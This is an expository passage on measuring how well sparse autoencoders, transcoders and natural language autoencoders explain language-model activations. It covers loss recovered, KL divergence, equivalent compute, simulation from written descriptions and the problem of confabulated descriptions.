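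Human ratings can also have the same weaknesses as the automated scores. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking people whether a description fits a neuron's strongest examples measures only recall. If Paulo and colleagues' raters saw only texts that activated the latent, as the rating scale suggests, they could not have noticed that a description was too general, because "animals" fits every example of a latent that fires only on dogs. A better test would give people the simulator's task, with texts that include near misses, and ask them to predict where the neuron fires before showing them the answer.

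## How much does the model's perplexity rise when the interpretation replaces the neurons?

The latents in a framework could all be understandable and still leave out much of what the model uses to predict text. The perplexity test can detect this by replacing the neurons' activations with the framework's reconstructions and measuring how much the model's perplexity rises. A framework that copies the neurons gets a perfect score on this test, as it does on the reconstruction test, so a good score is informative only if people can also understand the latents.

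### Substitution step by step

Substitution has five steps:

1. Run the original model on a large sample of text and record its cross-entropy loss.
2. Run it again as far as the chosen layer, and take the activations x on each token.
3. Use the encoder to compute the concept values fᵢ(x).
4. Use the decoder to turn these values into the rebuilt activations x̂.
5. Put x̂ in place of x, run the rest of the model with its ordinary weights, and record the new loss.

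If the loss rises by d nats, the perplexity is multiplied by eᵈ. A rise of 0.1 nats increases the perplexity by about 10.5 percent, and a rise of 1 nat multiplies it by about 2.7.

The rise in perplexity depends heavily on which activations researchers replace. If they replace the activations of one MLP, the residual stream still carries the earlier layers' outputs past it, but if they replace the residual stream itself, everything the later layers receive has to pass through the concepts. The encoder computes the concept values for this test, so researchers can run it before anyone has described the concepts. Predicting those values from written descriptions is a separate and harder test.

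### Loss recovered

A rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so many researchers report loss recovered instead:

loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with substitution) / (loss with ablation − original loss)

A score of 1 means that substitution does no harm, and 0 means that it is as bad as ablation.

The 79 percent recovery that Bricken and colleagues report for their autoencoder with 4,096 latents is measured against zero ablation of the MLP. Their largest autoencoder, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5 percent.

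The researchers warn against taking these numbers at face value. They expect a long tail of rare concepts, so each further percentage point should require more latents than the last. They also suspect that some latents are still polysemantic at weak activations and that others have no clear interpretation. Recovering 79 percent of the loss therefore doesn't mean anyone understands 79 percent of the layer. But removing or activating individual latents changed the model's predictions as expected, which the researchers take as evidence that the 79 percent figure is meaningful.

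### How the baseline changes the score

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raises the loss to 3, and setting it to zero raises the loss to 13. The loss recovered is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91 percent, even though the perplexity rises from 7.4 to 20.1.

The score is high because the baseline is bad. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the ablated model in this example does worse than random guessing. Almost any substitute that keeps the model roughly working will get a high score. One researcher said that GPT-2 would probably recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss on this measure.

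Mean ablation is usually a stricter baseline. It replaces the activations with their average over many tokens, which removes only what varies between tokens. If it raised the loss to 7 nats in the same example, the loss recovered would be 80 percent. But researchers have to specify which texts they averaged over.

| Measure | Result for the same substitution |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | 91 percent |
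| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 80 percent |
| Increase in loss | 1 nat, or 50 percent |
| Increase in perplexity | from 7.4 to 20.1, or 172 percent |

The choice of baseline does not affect the ranking of two autoencoders at the same site in the same model, because it rescales both scores in the same way. It matters when people compare scores across sites or models, or treat a score as the share of the model they have explained. For example, a score of 79 percent for the only MLP in a tiny model may reflect a better interpretation than a score of 95 percent for the residual stream of a large model.

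### Loss change and KL divergence

Reporting the change in loss avoids the baseline, but the same change can mean different things in different models. Lucius Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, though both multiply the perplexity by 1.65. Getting from 2.0 down to 1.5 takes far more training than getting from 5.0 to 4.5, which a weak model can do by learning simple patterns.

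Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the next token is "cat", and the model gives these probabilities:

| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| With substitution | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The loss is the same in both rows, although the model's first choice has changed from "dog" to "fox". Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects this change. If p is the original probability of each token and q is its probability after substitution,

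KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

which is 0.64 nats here. KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is closely related to loss: if the next tokens were drawn at random from the original model's own predictions, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence.

For this reason, Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL divergence to loss recovered. One reader objected that changes in the probabilities of wrong tokens may be noise that an interpretation need not explain. Gurnee replied that KL divergence gives little weight to tokens the original model thought unlikely, and that a good baseline would show how much noise to expect. The choice of metric depends on what the interpretation is for. Someone who wants to know why a model makes a particular mistake needs the substitute to make the same mistake, and loss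 can't show whether it does.

### Equivalent training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, suggest a more intuitive unit. They estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as the substituted one, and divide that by the compute used to train the original model. The estimate comes from a curve of loss against training compute for a family of similar models.

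An autoencoder with 16 million latents was trained on GPT-4's residual stream, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. On the zero-ablation measure, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss.

The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.1 nats, and a similar model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.3. If substitution raises the first model's loss to 2.3 and zero ablation raises it to 13, the loss recovered is 10.7/10.9, or 98.2 percent, even though the model with the substitution performs no better than the one trained with a tenth of the compute.

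Bushnaq thinks researchers should report this kind of figure because the usual ones mislead people outside the field. A model that has lost half or even 90 percent of its concepts may still predict common tokens well, so its loss rises by only a fraction of a nat. GPT-4's 10 percent was the best result he knew of. He roughly guessed that most autoencoders would score between 1 and 10 percent, but said he had found it hard to convert most published results into compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the GPT-4 figure to illustrate how much damage substitution does.

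The practical objections to the measure are that researchers need a series of smaller models trained in a similar way, and that a precise curve through their losses is difficult to obtain. Supporters reply that small models take little compute to train compared with the one under study, and that many model families already include them.

Another objection is that the figures are hard to compare across sites. Substitution usually does little damage at an attention layer's output, more at an MLP's, and the most in the residual stream. A poor autoencoder for an attention layer could therefore get a better compute figure than a good one for the residual stream. The researcher who raised this objection later partly withdrew it, because the compute figure could be rescaled against ablation, as loss is. Other measures based on substitution have the same problem, since different parts of a model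 contribute different amounts to its predictions.

### How much of the performance must an interpretation explain?

These conversions led to a debate about how high a score an interpretation needs. One researcher estimated that an interpretation of GPT-4 that explains less than 98 percent of its performance on web text leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. The percentage measures improvement over a simple predictor that uses only how common each token is, or only the token before it. If the estimate is right, such an interpretation might miss everything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5.

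One reply is that performance on all web text matters less if researchers only want to explain a narrow task. Suppose GPT-3.5 solves half as many programming problems as GPT-4. An interpretation that preserved 80 percent of GPT-4's score on those problems would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacks. The researcher who made the original estimate agreed, but expected this to be much harder than recovering 80 percent of the loss on web text. One wrong step usually makes a program fail, whereas a slightly worse prediction raises the average loss only slightly.

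Another reply is that the most dangerous abilities might appear suddenly from one generation of models to the next. An interpretation of the newer model could then capture such an ability even if substituting it gave a worse overall loss than the older model's. A loss averaged over web text could not confirm this, so testing the substituted model on the ability itself would be more direct. One researcher has also suggested talking to substituted models to find out how they are worse.

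### Why equal reconstruction errors can do unequal damage

A lower reconstruction error usually means less damage to the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues held sparsity fixed and varied only the number of latents, reconstruction error and the increase in loss were closely related. But at the same reconstruction error, TopK autoencoders raised the loss less than other kinds did, and the relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training.

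The reason is that a model is more sensitive to some changes in its activations than to others. If δ = x̂ − x is the error, then for small errors

change in loss ≈ g · δ

where g is the gradient, which records how fast the loss rises as each activation increases. Suppose a layer has two neurons and g is (0.1, 2). An error of (0.3, 0) adds about 0.03 nats, while an error of (0, 0.3) adds about 0.6. Both have a squared error of 0.09.

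*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log of a small experiment, gives an extreme example. An autoencoder with eight active latents explained 96 percent of the variance in a middle layer of the model Pythia-410M, but substituting its reconstruction for the layer's activations raised the loss by 76.5 percent. In the smaller Pythia-70M, a similar autoencoder explained only 81 percent of the variance, but substitution raised the loss by less, 66 percent.

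Explained variance was misleading because the larger model's activations varied about 18 times as much, mostly along a single direction. An autoencoder can explain most of this variance by reconstructing that direction accurately. The larger model's autoencoder explained a larger share of the variance than the smaller model's, but its squared error was 161 per token, compared with 44.

The difference between the two models' losses is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap and the autoencoders had trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, the order reversed, and loss rose by 8 percent for the larger model and 10 percent for the smaller one. In the follow-up *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?*, mongoobi (2026) calls the mismatch between the two measures "real but temporary".

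### Do autoencoders make unusually harmful errors?

Gurnee tested whether an autoencoder's errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He ran the test on 2 million tokens of text, using autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each token, he compared the effect of replacing the true activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and with a random point equally far from the true activation. The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer.

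He ruled out two simple explanations. Autoencoders tend to make activations too small, but changing only the length of the activation vector had almost no effect. Errors on many tokens could also add up, but the autoencoder's error still did more than twice as much damage when he changed only one token. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random point, and many others were far worse.

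Gurnee suggested that the random points might be an unfair comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, but the model uses only 500 of them. A random error would spread over all 1,000, so about half of its squared length would have no effect. An autoencoder learns from real activations, so its errors are more likely to fall in the dimensions the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with more realistic errors. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then moved the true activations in the direction of the difference between two artificial ones. They also tried differences between two real activations from other tokens.

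Gurnee's result held for purely random errors, but the more realistic errors usually did about as much damage as the autoencoders'. In the layer studied most closely, the results were nearly the same. The comparison varied considerably between layers, so some layers may still need further explanation. Autoencoder errors seem much less strange than they first appeared, but they still do more damage than a purely random error of the same size would lead us to expect.

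An autoencoder's errors could even be harmful because its concepts are right. A reader of Gurnee's post suggested that later layers respond to activations along particular directions and filter out small amounts of noise. A random error changes the activation only slightly along each of these directions, so the model may correct for it. If an autoencoder finds the right directions but gives one of them the wrong strength, the whole error falls along a direction the model uses. Gurnee thought the full explanation must be more complicated, because this one implies that nearly all of the autoencoder's errors would be unusually harmful, and many were not.

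### Substitutes trained on the model's output

If the loss matters more than the reconstruction error, researchers can train the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, do this with end-to-end training. The model itself stays fixed. At each step, they put the rebuilt activations into the model, run it to the end, and adjust the autoencoder to reduce

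KL divergence + φ × (sum of the latent strengths)

where φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The reconstruction error at the autoencoder's own layer does not appear in this objective.

In GPT-2 small, end-to-end autoencoders caused less than 45 percent of the rise in loss that ordinary ones caused at the same L0. To compare them in more detail, the researchers chose three autoencoders from layer 6 with similar rises in loss:

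| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The plain end-to-end autoencoder needed far fewer active latents than the ordinary one. But the activations in every later layer were much further from the originals, so the model was reaching similar predictions through different intermediate computations. Two end-to-end autoencoders with different random starting points also learned quite different concepts, while those learned by two ordinary ones were similar.

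For example, suppose a later layer makes "are" more likely when either of two directions is active, one for plural nouns and one for the word "they". After "the dogs", a substitute could activate the "they" direction instead of the plural-noun direction. The model would still predict "are" and the perplexity would not rise, but someone reading the concepts would get the wrong explanation. The mistake might show up only if another part of the model used the "they" direction for something else.

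To reduce this risk, Braun and colleagues added the squared error in all the later layers to the objective. This version (the last row of the table) produced activations in the final layers about as close to the originals as the ordinary autoencoder's, and it learned similar concepts from different starting points. Its automated description scores were as good as the ordinary autoencoder's at similar L0, and better in two of three layers at similar loss. The end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

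Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end latents to affect the model's output more strongly than ordinary ones, since training selects them for their effect on predictions. They found no stronger effect when they pushed the activations along individual latents' directions, and the plain end-to-end latents had the smallest effect of the three kinds. The comparison used similar L0 values, which may be unfair to autoencoders that need fewer active latents.

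A small change to an autoencoder may also be enough to improve the loss substantially. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on reconstruction and added KL divergence to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the extra loss from substitution by 20 to 50 percent, about as much as full end-to-end training. Other small adjustments gave similar gains, but combining them added little, so they probably all corrected the same error.

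The tuning did not make the concepts consistently more useful. Karvonen found that tuning ReLU autoencoders made it easier to find a single latent for a known concept, but harder to remove a misleading association from a classifier by deleting latents. A drop in perplexity from this kind of tuning is therefore weak evidence that the concepts have improved. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* instead adjusts the language model to work better with a fixed autoencoder. This also reduces the loss, but the researcher is then interpreting a slightly different model.

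### Replacing every MLP at once

Most of these experiments replace activations at one site. Explaining how a model works from start to finish requires replacements in many layers, and their errors can build up. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in a model with a cross-layer transcoder and kept the original attention layers. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the residual stream in one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

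They call the result a replacement model. In an 18-layer transformer, their largest transcoder had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and its average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the original's most likely token was correct but had a probability below 80 percent, so the two models would probably match more often on ordinary text. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

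A model that disagrees with the original on half the prompts is of limited use for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt, called a local replacement model. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the rebuilt one. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run. Because these corrections make the output match the original exactly, the interpretation has to be judged by how much of the output depends on them, rather than by perplexity.

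To measure this, the researchers draw a graph in which the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the corrections (called error nodes) all contribute to later latents and to the output. They take the absolute size of each contribution and scale the contributions into each node to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled contributions, the total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

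B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Two scores summarise the graph:

- **The replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node.
- **The completeness score** is the share of each node's direct inputs that do not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

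For example, suppose an output gets 80 percent of its input from one latent and 20 percent from an error node. The latent gets 75 percent of its input from the prompt and 25 percent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.8, so the score is

(1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it counts the last step as explained even when an earlier one is missing. On one real prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Their explanations involve longer chains of latents, and an error node can contribute at each extra step.

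These averages can hide complete failures. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The scores also don't measure how the model computed its attention patterns, because the local replacement model reuses them unchanged. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

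Even a graph with no error nodes could describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by making the same change to the activations in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Matching the original model's output on one prompt is therefore much easier than matching how it would respond to a change in its activations.

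*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders with VPD, a method that breaks down the model's weights instead of its activations. The researchers replaced all four MLPs of a small language model at once. At the same number of active parts (L0), VPD raised the loss less than both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, under each of three ways of counting those parts. But the methods had different training objectives, and Braun and colleagues' results show that changing the objective alone can more than halve the rise in loss.

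## Can written explanations replace the neurons?

In the substitution experiments described so far, an encoder computed the concept values, so the written descriptions were not used. In a stricter test, a simulator predicts the activations from the descriptions, and researchers put its predictions into the model. Success would meet all three criteria, because the simulator would have rebuilt the activations from descriptions that people can read, and the model would still work.

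### Replacing one neuron

Bills and colleagues proposed a version of this test for single neurons. They replace one neuron's activations with simulated ones, leave every other neuron alone, and compare the model's predictions with the original ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for the result, called the ablation score:

ablation score = 1 − (divergence with simulated activations) / (divergence with the mean activation)

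Both divergences are averages over many tokens. They measure how far the changed predictions are from the originals by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q with the midpoint m = (p + q)/2, this is

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The denominator comes from fixing the neuron at its average activation on every token, which requires no knowledge of when it fires. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 means the description was no more useful than the average. A misleading description can score below 0.

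One neuron has too little influence on perplexity for it to be a useful measure here. Suppose that fixing a neuron at its mean raises the loss from 3 nats to 3.0001. Perplexity rises by only 0.01 percent, so this replacement would look excellent even if nobody knew anything about the neuron. The ablation score compares the divergence caused by the simulation with the divergence caused by fixing the neuron at its mean. If these are 0.00007 and 0.00010, the score is 1 − 0.00007/0.00010 = 0.3.

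For changes this small, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the activation. If errors matter equally on all tokens and the simulated activations have the best possible scale, the ablation score is therefore about the square of the correlation between simulated and true activations. A correlation of 0.147, the average that Bills and colleagues found for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, would give an ablation score of about 0.02.

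Atkinson and Feucht explain that ablation scores take a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Both measures evaluate one neuron at a time, so neither captures how errors in different neurons add up. If other neurons can perform the same function, as with the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the ablation score's denominator is close to zero and the ratio may be mostly noise.

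### The cost of replacing a layer

To measure how much of a layer their interpretation explains, Bricken and colleagues suggested replacing all of the layer's activations with those predicted from explanations. They thought this would be a better measure than loss recovered.

They did not run the test because it would have cost too much. The simulator has to make a prediction for every latent on every token. For 100,000 latents and a single text of 4,096 tokens, that is about 410 million predictions, which they estimated would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. This is about $3 to $6 per token. A reliable measurement would need many texts. They noted that cheaper approximations might exist.

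### Rewriting one MLP in Pythia 160M

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, carried out the test on a small model, Pythia 160M. They replaced only the MLP in its sixth layer, in five steps:

1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent from texts that activated it.
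3. Llama 3 8B received a description and a text, and rated from 0 to 9 how active the latent would be on the text's last token. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each one. For 10,000 texts and all the latents, this took about 328 million predictions.
4. They converted the ratings into activations by a method called quantile normalisation, and kept the 32 strongest for each text.
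5. The transcoder's decoder turned these activations into an MLP output. The researchers put this output into Pythia and measured the loss on the next token.

They needed the fourth step, quantile normalisation, because Llama predicted high activations far too often. This step keeps the order of a latent's ratings but changes their values. The highest rating becomes the latent's highest activation, the median rating becomes its median activation, and so on. If a latent is active on 1 token in 1,000, only the top 0.1 percent of its ratings stay above zero.

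The conversion gives the simulator data on how often and how strongly each latent fires, which the descriptions do not include. It is also imprecise. The average latent is active on 32 of every 32,768 tokens, or about 0.1 percent, so 10,000 ratings include only about ten cases where it should be active. With 1,000 ratings, or about one such case per latent, the loss was much worse.

To show how much damage each replacement did, they compared the loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia, saved during training:

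| What replaces the MLP | Training data for an ordinary Pythia with a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true latent activations | 25 percent |
| Transcoder with activations simulated from descriptions | 10–15 percent |
| Zero output | about the same as with simulated activations |
| Transcoder with simulated activations, not normalised | almost none |

The percentages are rough because Pythia's loss on these texts did not fall steadily during training. But regardless of the percentages, after 328 million predictions the model did only slightly better than if the simulator had ignored the descriptions and marked every latent inactive. This baseline is also lenient, as it is for loss recovered. The researchers got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer.

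They also tried replacing only some of the latents and keeping the true activations of the others. When they chose the latents whose descriptions had the highest detection scores, the loss was again only slightly better than if they had set those latents to zero. When they chose latents at random, the loss was worse than if they had set them to zero, so using the description of a typical latent did more harm than removing the latent. Without normalisation, they could not simulate even 20 percent of the latents and still preserve the model's performance.

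One variant clearly beat the zero baseline. For it, the researchers matched the ratings to the true activations on the test texts instead of on a separate sample of 10 million tokens. They expect that 100,000 ratings per latent would give a similar improvement without using the test texts, but they could not afford to check.

Even a perfect simulation would have left part of the MLP unexplained. Paulo and Belrose's transcoder has a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the MLP's input to the output. The skip connection makes the transcoder more accurate, but it bypasses the latents, so none of the descriptions covers it.

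### False alarms when almost every latent is inactive

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity, which here means the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly calls inactive. On each token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. With a specificity of 99 percent, the number of false alarms is

0.01 × 32,736 ≈ 330

which is ten times the number of latents that are really active. The table shows how the problem changes with specificity, assuming that the simulator also finds all 32 active latents.

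| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of "active" predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 6,547 | 0.5 percent |
| 99 percent | 327 | 9 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 33 | 49 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 3 | 91 percent |

The measured specificity was around 80 percent. Each false alarm adds a wrong direction to the MLP's output, which explains why simulating a random latent can be worse than deleting it.

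A detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts would hide this problem, because a description with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would score 99 percent.

Keeping only the strongest predictions limits false alarms but doesn't make the predictions more accurate. Quantile normalisation turns most false alarms into zeros, but it does the same to many correct predictions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the descriptions are not specific enough before normalisation and not sensitive enough after it. They suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so it has to describe what distinguishes them.

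### Sensitivity and activation values in Gemma 2 9B

An earlier study by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, measured the simulator's errors separately. It used a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, and a sparse autoencoder in layer 11 with about 131,000 latents, of which around 50 are active on a typical token. The simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, had to identify active latents, identify inactive ones, and predict the strength of the active ones.

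It usually found fewer than half of the active latents:

| Simulator and descriptions | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Descriptions based on the strongest activations | 0.34 |
| Descriptions based on the whole activation range | 0.42 |
| The same, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as simulator | 0.44 |
| The same, with Llama 3.1 8B and each description's detection score | 0.57 |
| The same, with Llama 3.1 8B and each description's fuzzing score | 0.58 |

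Giving the simulator a score for each description helped more than using a model almost nine times as large. The scores show which descriptions are reliable, so the simulator can make more confident predictions from those.

Missing half the active latents might be tolerable if they were the weak ones. With the autoencoder's true activations, the researchers could keep only the strongest 20 percent of active latents and get predictions roughly as close to the model's originals as with all of them. When they chose latents at random, they needed most of them to get equally close. The simulator found strong latents more often than weak ones, but when it missed some of the strongest, the KL divergence could exceed 10 nats.

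The false alarms were a bigger obstacle. A specificity of 90 percent means about 13,000 false alarms per token, when only 50 latents are active. Raising the simulator's confidence threshold did not solve this. At a threshold of 50 percent, it predicted that about 9,000 latents were active and found 40 percent of the truly active ones, so only about 1 in 450 of its positive predictions was right. At 99.9 percent, it still predicted about 170 active latents, and any given active latent had only a 1 percent chance of being among them.

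The researchers tested predictions of activation values only on active latents, which made the task easier. Even so, the correlation between predicted and true values was only about 0.2, so the predictions explained about 4 percent of the variance. A description such as "words associated with reputation" contains little information about whether a latent's activation should be 2 or 8. The simulator would have to guess from how well the text seems to fit the description, which may be unrelated to how the latent works.

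### Natural language autoencoders

One response to these failures is to stop describing latents in advance and write a new description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to do this. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector AR(z). Training minimises

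average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and texts. This is the reconstruction test with English text in place of concept values.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write those that led to smaller errors.

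Explained variance reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, for models including Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes much more training. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage raised explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

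These numbers are not directly comparable with those for Pythia. The activations come from the residual stream instead of the neurons, and the researchers scale them all to length 1, so the reconstruction covers only their direction. The verbaliser also needs the true activation as input. Paulo and Belrose's simulator had to predict activations from the text alone, so it needed descriptions of when each latent fires. A natural language autoencoder describes what is present on one token but gives no general rule for when any neuron will fire.

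### What keeps the text readable

The training objective does not require readable text, only tokens that the reconstructor can decode. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their explained variance kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two methods to prevent this. Before the reinforcement learning, they train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is shown a text and asked which features a language model would use to predict the next token. This initial training gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the verbaliser for moving far from its starting point. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries are Claude's guesses about which features a model might use, and that these guesses may introduce unknown biases.

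Readable text could still contain a hidden code. To check for one, the researchers altered the descriptions and measured how well the reconstructor still performed. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing them to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but compression also removes information. These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. They do not rule out false statements that help the reconstructor, because paraphrasing or translating a false statement preserves its meaning.

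Writing quality declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that with enough training the text would turn into a code, though they have not seen this happen.

### False claims in readable text

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, for a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring on neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

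Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet when another model used only the description to pick the text's true continuation from ten options, it was right at least 96 percent of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of information, even though most of their claims are unreliable.

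One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but "Ellzell" ends in the same four letters as "Grizzell", and such near misses may have helped with reconstruction.

A claim that the source text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. The model may be predicting a word that has not yet appeared, and a check against the text cannot detect this. But researchers can easily check only the claims about the source text. If most of these are unreliable, researchers have little reason to trust the claims about what the model is computing.

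Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues, who retrained autoencoders on three open models, found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. A combined index of these claims and defects had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with explained variance. Lek and colleagues counted unsupported claims as well as demonstrably false ones, which may explain part of the difference.

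Lek and colleagues also show that a true description can leave squared error unchanged. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half of the possibilities, but the remaining two cancel out when averaged. The reconstructor's best guess is no better than before, and the expected squared error stays at 2.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "north or south" now helps the reconstructor choose north. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

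| Model | Squared error | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 percent | 72 percent |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78 percent | 61 percent |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81 percent | 73 percent |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions, and they had fewer writing defects. Most of their claims were still unsupported.

Rewarding accuracy directly can also make explanations vague. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser became vague. It described a page of music tags such as "indie, folk, psychedelic" as "Music listing involving release or artist context". Using the reward only in the last 50 training steps made the claims more accurate with much less vagueness.

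### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A library's shelf number identifies a book without describing its contents, and a false description can likewise identify an activation.

Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that he took this mostly as confirmation that the training worked, rather than evidence that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better than his method did.

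A verbaliser could also identify an activation by copying the text that produced it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, which reached an explained variance of 0.64. One of their natural language autoencoders, which read the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, reached about 0.8. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard version. An explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything beyond the recent text.

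Other results suggest that the descriptions do contain more. Bazzani and Mossing asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the document. The descriptions put into words information that Qwen represents but does not report well.

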